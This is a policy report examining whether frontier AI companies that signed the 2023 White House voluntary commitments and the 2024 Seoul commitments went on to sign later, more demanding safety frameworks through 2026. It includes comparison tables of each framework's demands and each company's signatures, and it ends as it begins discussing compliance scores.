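# Do frontier AI developers that adopt early voluntary safety frameworks adopt later, more demanding ones?

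## What voluntary safety frameworks have frontier AI developers been asked to adopt?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since July 2023, governments and industry bodies have asked these companies to adopt a series of voluntary safety commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting them from theft. Many companies agreed, and many also wrote their own safety policies.

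The question is whether a company that accepts an early, fairly easy undertaking later accepts harder ones, and whether it does what it promised. Much public policy assumes that it will. The White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented the Biden administration's first commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When eight more companies accepted them that September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as an "important bridge to government action". The language was much the same three years later. In IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), James Arroyo, whose foundation ran the talks behind the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, describes that text as "the beginning not the end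 of the AI story".

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) left open whether the first White House commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it. Companies might sign the easy commitments and stop there, in which case a government that had waited for them to adopt more demanding ones would have lost several years.

The claim at issue here is that voluntary promises lead the same companies to make stricter ones. Whether voluntary promises lead to law is a separate question, since a government could pass a strict law even if no company had taken any voluntary steps.

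### Two kinds of framework and three stages of uptake

In this report, "voluntary framework" covers both joint commitments and frontier safety policies. A joint commitment is a set of safety pledges that someone, usually a government, offers to several companies at once and that no law requires them to accept. A frontier safety policy is a document a company publishes on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

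Company policies and joint commitments differ mostly in who controls the wording. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes but cannot change a joint commitment alone, though it can neglect one. Joint commitments tend to be general because rivals with different business models have to agree on the wording, so readers who want detail need the company policies.

Uptake of a framework has three stages, and a company can stop at any of them. The company signs the framework (or publishes it, if the framework is its own policy), carries it out, and keeps to it when doing so puts the company at a disadvantage. Companies signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 by letting the British and Korean governments add their names to a list. Carrying out the commitments meant writing a policy with risk thresholds and assessing models against it. Keeping to them could one day mean holding back a finished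 model while a competitor sells a similar one. Signing without changing anything in practice is called symbolic adoption, and an outsider cannot tell which companies have done this from the list of signatures alone.

Companies that signed the same commitment in the same round form a signatory cohort. The seven companies of July 2023 are one cohort and the eight of September 2023 are another. Researchers can track whether a cohort signs later frameworks, but repeated signing has at least two explanations. Earlier adoption may cause some of the later adoption, which is the carry-over effect. Or a company may have persistent traits, such as its size or its leaders' beliefs, that would have led it to sign the later frameworks even if the earlier ones had never existed. Only a carry-over effect gives a government a reason to start with an easy framework in the hope that companies will then adopt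 more demanding ones.

Compliance routines could explain carry-over from one framework to the next. A compliance routine is a standing team, document, test or approval step that a firm sets up to meet one undertaking and can reuse for the next. Internal advocates, meaning employees, executives or directors who press the firm to adopt undertakings or keep them, could also explain it. Ownership may matter as well, because a listed firm, whose shares trade on a public stock exchange, answers to different people from a privately held lab.

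### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies. The companies promised the following.

1. **Testing.** They would carry out internal and external red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities, for all major public releases of new models within scope, and would draw on independent experts. The text singles out biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias.
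2. **Information sharing.** They would "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, and would set up or join a forum for the purpose.
3. **Security.** They would protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, by limiting access to staff who need it, running an insider-threat programme and storing the weights in a suitably secure environment.
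4. **Outside reports of flaws.** They would offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find and responsibly disclose weaknesses, or extend their existing bug bounty programmes to AI systems.
5. **Marking of AI-generated content.** They would develop watermarks or provenance data for audio and images, along with tools to check whether a given item came from their own system.
6. **Public reports.** For each significant new model within scope they would publish its capabilities and limits, the safety evaluations conducted and the results of adversarial testing.
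7. **Research on societal risks**, including bias, discrimination and privacy.
8. **Beneficial uses.** They would support AI systems that help with problems such as climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

The eighth commitment is hardly about safety, and most of these companies had commercial reasons to do it anyway. Several of the others are promises to invest in, prioritise or work toward something, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. The testing and reporting commitments are firmer, since an outsider can at least check whether a report exists.

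The scope clause limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, represented by GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. This excluded every model already on the market and, read literally, any new model that only matched GPT-4.

Ee and O'Brien found a more serious gap in the commitments, which do not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming in testing, briefly report it and release the model without breaking its commitments. The companies also did not settle when they would release model weights openly, which Meta and most of the others disagreed about. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, observed in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading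 AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement included no way to hold the companies to account.

The companies intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A change of president or a newer voluntary text therefore does not end the commitments a company made in 2023.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further signatories up to February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, also contains the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

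Its central demand has a date attached. Each signatory undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France held in February 2025. In the terms used here, a joint commitment obliged each company to write a frontier safety policy. Eight numbered paragraphs set out what the companies' approach has to include:

- Paragraph I covers risk assessment across the life of a model: before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
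- Paragraph II contains the main novelty. Companies must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
- Under III they describe the measures that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights.
- Under IV they set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below it.
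- V requires continued investment in all of this.
- VI deals with internal accountability: roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.
- VII requires public transparency about implementation, with an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial matters to a disproportionate degree.
- VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models and their adherence to the policy.

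Paragraphs II and IV close the gap that Ee and O'Brien had found ten months earlier by attaching a consequence to test results, at least on paper. The scope is also wider, because the Seoul commitments define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which includes models that only match them.

The Seoul text also repeats all eight items on the White House list, in order and in nearly the same words, as "current best practices", so companies that signed both texts signed those items twice. The red-teaming commitment is slightly narrower in Seoul. The 2023 version names societal risks alongside misuse and national security, whereas the Seoul version is for "severe and novel threats".

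The commitments are weak mainly because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from home governments only "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. This makes it harder to tell when a company has stopped keeping the commitments, because one that loosens its policy in this way may still claim to comply.

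### The other joint commitments, and how demanding each one is

The series includes seven other texts. On 30 October 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, along with eleven guiding principles (The National Law Review, 2023). In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with close ties to the government, published safety commitments for Chinese companies that cover risk management, testing before release, data and infrastructure security, transparency and research. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. The other four, all from 2026, are the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the Dumfries House Principles.

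A framework is more demanding than another if it requires more of the company on at least one of five features:

- **Scope** is the range of risks, models and stages of work that the text covers. A text on one or two themes rates low. One that covers a wide range throughout development and use rates high.
- **Precision** is low for general aims, medium for named actions, and high where the core undertakings come with thresholds, deadlines or detailed measures that an outsider could check.
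- **Outside checking** is low if the text recommends it or leaves it to the company's discretion, medium if companies promise to let outsiders test models, and high if outsiders also examine whether the company's controls work.
- **Consequences of failure** are low if the company only undertakes to fix or interrupt what goes wrong. They are medium if it must hold a model back, and high if an authority can impose a penalty.
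- **Cost to the firm** is low for a statement or a set of statistics, medium for standing staff, tests or audits, and high where the company may have to delay or give up a product.

The marks in the table are this report's editorial judgements. No government or signatory has issued such ratings, and another reader could reasonably rate several of the entries one step higher or lower.

| Date | Joint commitment | Main content | Scope | Precision | Outside checking | Consequences of failure | Cost to the firm |
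|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Red-teaming, weight security, public reports | Medium | Medium | Medium | None | Medium |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Guidance on managing risk throughout a system's life | High | Medium | Low | None | Low |
| May 2024 | Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | A published policy with risk thresholds by February 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
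| December 2024 | Chinese industry commitments | Risk management, testing, data and infrastructure security | Medium | Medium | Low | None | Medium |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Detailed measures for meeting the EU's AI Act | High | High | High | High | High |
| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Usage statistics, tests in more languages | Low | Medium | None | None | Low |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
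| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Independent evaluation, incident reports, means of shutdown | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ten principles for human-centred AI | High | Low | None | None | Low |

Two of the rows fit the definition of a joint commitment only loosely. One is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which provides "voluntary guidance". The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) says that companies, universities and public bodies may all endorse it. Endorsing guidance demands less than signing an undertaking, which is why the code rates low on how much it demands. Some companies still treated it as a continuation of earlier commitments. Inflection AI, a member of the first White House cohort,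 described the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on the July commitments.

The EU Code is a loose fit for the opposite reason. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way, and the European Commission can fine companies that break them. The Code's high mark for consequences therefore mainly reflects the Act. A company may sign because its legal department considers the Code the cheapest way to comply, so signing is weaker evidence of the company's willingness to bind itself than signing the Seoul commitments.

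The White House Accord asks for more outside checking than any earlier framework except the EU Code. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of oversight: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that problems are fixed. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Seoul commitments required an outside audit of a company's controls or gave the board a role. However, the companies choose their own auditors. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

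The Accord is also very short. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as two pages long, with one page for signatures. The provisions reported in the press do not include a threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, a promise to hold a model back or a duty to publish a policy. The ratings in the table are for the text of 29 September. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a White House task force later set deadlines for all four layers. If those deadlines are counted as part of the Accord, its precision rating would be high.

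The Paris Call has a longer list of undertakings, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes most fully. Developers promise to inform the public of their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, establish ways to interrupt their operation, and strengthen internal oversight. Evaluations will focus on cyber, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical misuse and on loss of control, and the signatories will put the non-sensitive results in a common public repository. The repository and the arrangements for reporting serious incidents are new, but the first White House cohort had already promised to report capabilities and limits in July 2023.

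The Paris Call sets no agreed point at which a company must stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes the absence of shared risk limits, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor a sanctions regime in the French presidency's communiqué. A promise to build an off switch is worth having, but without a threshold, the company alone decides whether to use the switch.

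The New Delhi commitments may be useful, but they hardly deal with severe risk. Signatories agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to evaluate those systems in a wider range of languages and cultural contexts. The statistics are due by the next AI summit, which Hindustan Times' *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* places in Switzerland. Companies can choose which systems to evaluate and which tools and benchmarks to use, as The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, who complained that loss of control and national security came up constantly in the corridors but never reached the official outcome. A developer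 that signed in Seoul and then in New Delhi therefore signed a later text without taking on any new commitments on severe risks.

The Dumfries House Principles show why scope alone is a poor guide to how demanding a framework is. They cover a wider range of subjects than any other text in the table, including human dignity, the environment, work, education, prudence at the frontier and human accountability. But IT-Online reports that they offer a frame for judging choices and are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and LaCasse reports that it is unclear how binding they are. It is hard to think of a developer's decision that would plainly violate them.

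Of the eight texts that follow the first in the table, three (Seoul, the EU Code and the Accord) rank higher than the text directly above them on some features and lower on none. Three others (the Chinese commitments, New Delhi and the Paris Call) rank lower on some features and higher on none. The G7 code and the Dumfries House Principles are each broader in scope than the text above them but rank lower on at least one other feature.

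The ratings are uneven partly because the list combines texts addressed to different developers. The Chinese commitments addressed Chinese companies, many of which had signed nothing earlier, so their lower ratings do not mean that the Seoul signatories retreated. For American and European developers, the texts became more demanding, more or less, between July 2023 and July 2025, from the White House commitments through Seoul to the EU Code. That trend did not continue in 2026, when all four texts rated below Seoul on precision, consequences and cost.

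A framework counts as "more demanding" if it is stricter on just one feature, so two frameworks can each be more demanding than the other. Only the Accord requires an outside audit of controls, and only Seoul requires thresholds and a readiness to abandon a model. A company that signed both moved to stricter terms on one feature and weaker terms on others. Anyone claiming that a developer has gone on to a stricter framework therefore has to name the feature on which it is stricter.

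## Which early signatories signed the later frameworks?

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all five of the main joint commitments on severe risks: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, the White House Accord and the Paris Call. The other five companies in the first White House cohort all signed the Seoul commitments, but none has signed all three later commitments. Google has not signed the Paris Call, Microsoft has not signed the Accord, and Amazon has signed neither. Meta refused to sign the EU Code and has not signed the Paris Call. Inflection AI has signed nothing since Seoul.

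### The signatures, company by company

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists three rounds of White House signatories: seven companies in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, after it launched Apple Intelligence. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names the sixteen original Seoul signatories, and MLex (2025) reports that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined them in February 2025. The EU Code signatories are those listed in September 2026 in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the Accord's signatories, and the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration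 on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names those of the Paris Call.

Where a signature is missing, "Refused" in the table means the company said publicly that it would not sign. "Unknown" means its name is not on the list and no reason is publicly known, so the company may have declined, not been invited, or not yet decided. "Not invited" is an inference, and the table uses it only for Chinese developers and the two White House texts. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump presented the technology at the signing as a contest with China that one side would lose, so an invitation to a Chinese developer seems very unlikely.

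| Company | White House 2023–24 | Seoul 2024–25 | EU Code 2025 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First White House cohort** | | | | | |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown (attended) | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown |
| Inflection AI | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
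| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown (attended) | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Second White House cohort** | | | | | |
| Cohere | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Signed |
| IBM | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Signed | Signed (2025) | Unknown | Signed | Unknown |
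| Palantir | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (attended) | Unknown |
| Adobe, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Third White House round** | | | | | |
| Apple | Signed (2024) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **No White House signature in 2023–24** | | | | | |
| xAI | Unknown | Signed | Signed in part | Signed | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | Unknown | Signed | Signed | Unknown | Signed |
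| G42, Magic, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai | Not invited | Signed | Unknown | Not invited | Unknown |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not invited | Unknown | Unknown | Not invited | Unknown |
| Black Forest Labs, Domyn | Unknown | Unknown | Signed | Unknown | Signed |
| Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Signed |

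Another eleven companies, among them Aleph Alpha, Fastweb and ServiceNow, have signed the EU Code and none of the other four texts.

Meta's is the only refusal in the table, and Microsoft's position on the Accord comes closest to a second. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft circulated before the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended. Microsoft may well have read the Accord and decided against it. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon has given a reason, and an executive might also leave without signing because the lawyers had not finished.

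The lists also change. Nvidia signed the Seoul commitments almost nine months after the summit, so anyone who counted in May 2024 would have put it among the companies that stopped. The EU list has shrunk from some 26 signatories on the first day, as reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), to 21 in September 2026, with xAI listed separately. Accexible was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was gone by September. All the large developers that Euronews named at the start are still on the list.

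### The first two White House cohorts

All seven companies that signed the White House voluntary commitments in July 2023 also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Of the eight companies that joined the White House commitments in September 2023, Cohere and IBM signed at the summit and Nvidia signed later. Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI never appeared on the list of signatories.

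Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If ten Seoul signatures were assigned at random among these fifteen companies, all seven of the first cohort would get one about 2% of the time. But the two cohorts contained different kinds of company from the start. In the second cohort, Adobe and Stability AI are best known for image generators, Palantir and Salesforce for software that organisations run their work on, and Scale AI for preparing the data that other companies train on. Wang and colleagues point out that some White House signatories largely don't develop models, and argue that identical commitments therefore suited some of the companies badly. A company without a frontier model has little to put in a policy that sets thresholds for when frontier models become too dangerous.

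The White House seems to have noticed the difference too, because it changed the scope clause between the two rounds. Wang and colleagues record that the September version measured new models against the signatory's own best model instead of the industry frontier. Under the July wording, the promises about particular models might have covered nothing that a company well behind the frontier was likely to build. The second cohort therefore signed a text adjusted to companies that were not leading the field. The Seoul commitments returned to a definition based on the most advanced models in existence.

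Differences in business only partly explain who signed, because a company evidently did not need a frontier model to sign at Seoul. Samsung signed, as did Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and IBM, whose models are mostly modest ones for business customers.

Governments chose which companies to approach, which also makes the seven-out-of-seven figure less impressive. The July 2023 list was roughly the companies the White House considered important in frontier AI. Ten months later the British and Korean governments needed their own list, and they would have put much the same companies at the top even if the White House had never asked anyone to sign. Some of the overlap also came through earlier agreements with Britain. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that eight of the sixteen original signatories had already agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to give deeper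 access to their models before release.

The leading developers of 2023 all went on to sign a second text that was stricter than the first on every feature except outside checking, where the two were about equal. We cannot tell whether signing the first text influenced their decision to sign the second, given the size and make-up of the two cohorts.

### The July 2023 cohort after Seoul

After Seoul, each later text attracted fewer of the original seven than the one before.

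| Joint commitment | First cohort (7 companies) | Second cohort (8 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024–25 | 7 (100%) | 3 (38%) |
| EU Code, 2025 | 5 (71%) | 2 (25%) |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 4 (57%) | 1 (13%) |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 3 (43%) | 1 (13%) |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | 0 | 0 |

Part of the fall is due to Inflection AI, which was no longer a frontier developer by 2025. Without it, the share still falls, from five of six companies to four and then three. But with so few companies, one company's decision changes the share by 17 percentage points.

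Five of the seven early signatories signed the EU Code, the strictest framework in the series. Fewer signed the Accord and the Paris Call, which are less demanding on most features. Who hosted a framework seems to have mattered at least as much as its contents. Microsoft signed the EU Code and the Paris Call but not the 2026 American Accord, while Meta did roughly the opposite. Google signed the EU Code and the Accord but has so far not signed the Paris Call.

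Google and Meta could still sign the Paris Call, which was open to new endorsements from the day it appeared. Stanciuc reported on 10 November that neither had signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported the same, but neither report describes a refusal. Both were certainly among the companies France was talking to. ABC Color describes the November meeting as a continuation of talks at the G7 summit in Evian in June, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* places Google DeepMind and Meta's Alex Wang at those talks, along with the heads of Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, who all signed later. Someone therefore probably asked Google and Meta to sign, and they may have declined privately or may still be reviewing the text. Attendance is a poor guide to which companies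 signed, since ABC Color counts executives from seven companies at the November meeting and ten companies signed.

If Google refused to sign the Paris Call, that would be of some interest, because Google signed the earlier Seoul commitments. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists those commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork for the call.

The Accord's membership has not changed since the lunch. The same six companies met the White House task force on 3 December to agree on dates for carrying out the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists xAI as SpaceX.

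No percentage makes sense for the Dumfries House Principles, because there was apparently nothing to sign. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) states that the companies helped to draft the principles but that none formally signed them. Freedom Bunker is a small outlet and weak evidence on its own, but reports from larger outlets do not contradict it. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed to the text, and Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says they helped to develop it. Neither mentions a signature. According to Freedom Bunker, royal sources cited the companies' work on the draft and their presence at the reception as proof of support. By that looser standard, five of the original seven took part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Attending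 a reception at Buckingham Palace shows little commitment, so it would be a mistake to add these five to a count of repeat signatures.

### What a signature on the EU Code adds to the AI Act

The AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Commission published the Code. They apply to all such providers, whether or not they signed the Code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

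The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which covers only the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Only this third chapter resembles the Seoul commitments.

A company that signs the Code can point to it when the European Commission asks how the company meets the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* requires non-signatories to use "other means", so in practice they must design their own methods and persuade the regulator that these are good enough. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect lighter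 scrutiny and smaller fines.

Signatures on the Code also differ in what they cover, because the safety chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model. A regional telecoms company can therefore be listed as a full signatory with only the transparency and copyright chapters to follow, while OpenAI's signature covers all three. Only the signatories near the frontier matter for the question of who went on to stricter safety commitments, and most of the 21 are not. Frontier developers did sign widely: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter.

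### Meta's refusal

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in a public post that Europe was on the wrong path on AI. He argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

The first complaint is odd because the Code's main selling point is legal certainty. It makes more sense if Meta thought the wording was loose enough for a regulator to hold signatories to things they had not meant to promise. The second complaint matters more for interpreting the refusal. If Kaplan is right, the Code adds duties that the law does not impose, and Meta declined to take them on. If the Commission is right that the Code only sets out how to meet existing duties, Meta gave up a convenient way to comply but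 still has the same duties. The truth probably lies between the two and varies by measure.

Either way, Meta is still a Seoul signatory, and its refusal is a smaller break with its earlier commitments than the headlines suggested. Refusing did have drawbacks, if Bertuzzi's account of the scrutiny and fines is correct, and other American developers weighed them differently. Google shared some of Meta's doubts. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Bertuzzi reports that the American government also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Six large American companies signed despite these objections.

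Fourteen months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the principal author of the Accord. According to Stan, who draws on reports by Semafor and Politico, the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, where Huang helped to collect support. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and officials also contributed to the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Zuckerberg told reporters on the day that the Accord was "a start".

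Meta, the only company that openly refused a joint commitment, went on to write the next one, the Accord. The Accord rates lower than the EU Code on every feature except outside checking, where the two are equal. Meta has shown that it will sign a voluntary framework when it likes the terms. Nothing it has signed is stricter than the Seoul commitments, except that the Accord calls for an outside audit.

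### xAI's signature of one chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed the EU Code's safety and security chapter and left out the other two. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The Decoder quotes its explanation, which conceded that the Act and the Code contain a part that promotes safety, called the other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and objected to the copyright provisions as overreach.

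The table lists xAI as having signed in part, but the one chapter it accepted covers nearly everything that matters for severe risks. That chapter is the most demanding of the three and the only one that concerns dangerous capabilities. The two xAI rejected deal with documentation and the use of other people's work as training data. Ranking the companies by the number of chapters signed would wrongly put xAI behind Aleph Alpha.

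xAI's choice is useful evidence for another reason. With most signatures on the Code it is impossible to tell whether the company wanted the safety provisions or merely the legal convenience of the package. xAI took the package apart. It still had a legal motive, since Article 55 would apply to it anyway, but it objected in public to the parts it disliked and did not object to the safety part. Meta had the same option and did not use it. That suggests Meta's objections were not confined to copyright, although Kaplan's short statement does not say which measures he had in mind.

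### Late entrants

Neither xAI nor Mistral signed the White House commitments. Both were founded in 2023 and were just starting out when the first companies signed. Since then, xAI has signed Seoul, the safety chapter of the Code and the Accord, and Mistral has signed Seoul, the whole Code and the Paris Call. They have signed at least as many later texts as Meta and Amazon, which signed the White House commitments and have each signed two texts since.

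A broader count supports the idea that easy commitments prepare a company for harder ones, although these two companies are evidence against it. Of the twenty companies that have signed the Seoul commitments, ten had signed the White House text first. Nine of those ten, all but Inflection, went on to sign at least one of the EU Code, the Accord and the Paris Call. Of the other ten, only xAI and Mistral did.

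The difference between nine and two may partly reflect where the companies are based. Nine of the ten with a White House signature are American, and the tenth, Cohere, is Canadian. Eight of the ten without one are based in China, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or France. The Accord was entirely American, and the EU Code matters to a company only if it offers models in Europe, so Naver and Samsung may have had less reason to sign. The newcomers that compete with American developers for the same customers behave much like those developers, whether or not they signed in 2023.

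Black Forest Labs and Domyn started later still, with the EU Code, and then signed the Paris Call. The latest texts are the Accord and the Paris Call. All six signatories of the Accord had signed at Seoul, and five of them had also signed the White House commitments. Only five of the ten companies that signed the Paris Call had signed at Seoul, so an early signature was not a condition of signing later.

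### Companies that stopped signing

Inflection AI is the only member of the first cohort for which the Seoul commitments were the last framework it signed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses. Its absence from the later lists therefore doesn't show that it found the terms too strict.

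Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, two months after it had lost the people who built its models. It agreed to set thresholds for severe risk in frontier models, but it had largely given up on making such models, so the agreement required almost nothing of it. In a tally of repeat signatures, Inflection's counts as much as OpenAI's. If Inflection hadn't signed, the first cohort's score at Seoul would be six out of seven, or six out of six with the company excluded.

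Six other companies, Apple and the five from the second cohort, signed the White House text but none of the later texts in the table. At least two of them were represented at events linked to those texts. Palantir's executives attended the lunch where others signed the Accord. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, was at the June talks in Evian, according to The Next Web, and Freedom Bunker lists the company among the guests at Buckingham Palace. Salesforce may reasonably regard the undertakings as a matter for the companies that train the largest models, but it has not said why it did not sign.

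### Chinese developers

Three Chinese companies have signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu was among the original sixteen signatories, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit. None of the three has signed any other international text in the table. They had only two later chances, the EU Code and the Paris Call, since they were probably not asked to join the Accord.

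Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are on neither the Seoul list nor the EU list. DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry commitments of December 2024 and is the clearest case of a leading developer whose commitments on severe risk are domestic. The Chinese commitments rate below the Seoul commitments on all five features, so DeepSeek's signature is not evidence that it would accept thresholds or agree to withhold a model.

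The absence of Chinese signatories might mean more for the EU Code than for the other later texts. Any provider of general-purpose models may sign the Code at any time, and the Act applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, as well as to Meta. But unlike Meta, no Chinese developer has publicly refused to sign, and a company with few European customers could have left the Code unsigned without forming a view of its contents.

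## Did signatories carry out what they had signed?

Most companies carried out part of what they had signed. By the end of 2024, the average signatory of the White House commitments had published evidence of keeping about half of its promises. All 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety policy by February 2025, and 12 had done so by December 2025. At least two of the other eight have signed further commitments.

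### The scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the fullest check, covering all 16 White House signatories. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the White House text. They looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded press reports and leaks. Two members of the team separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

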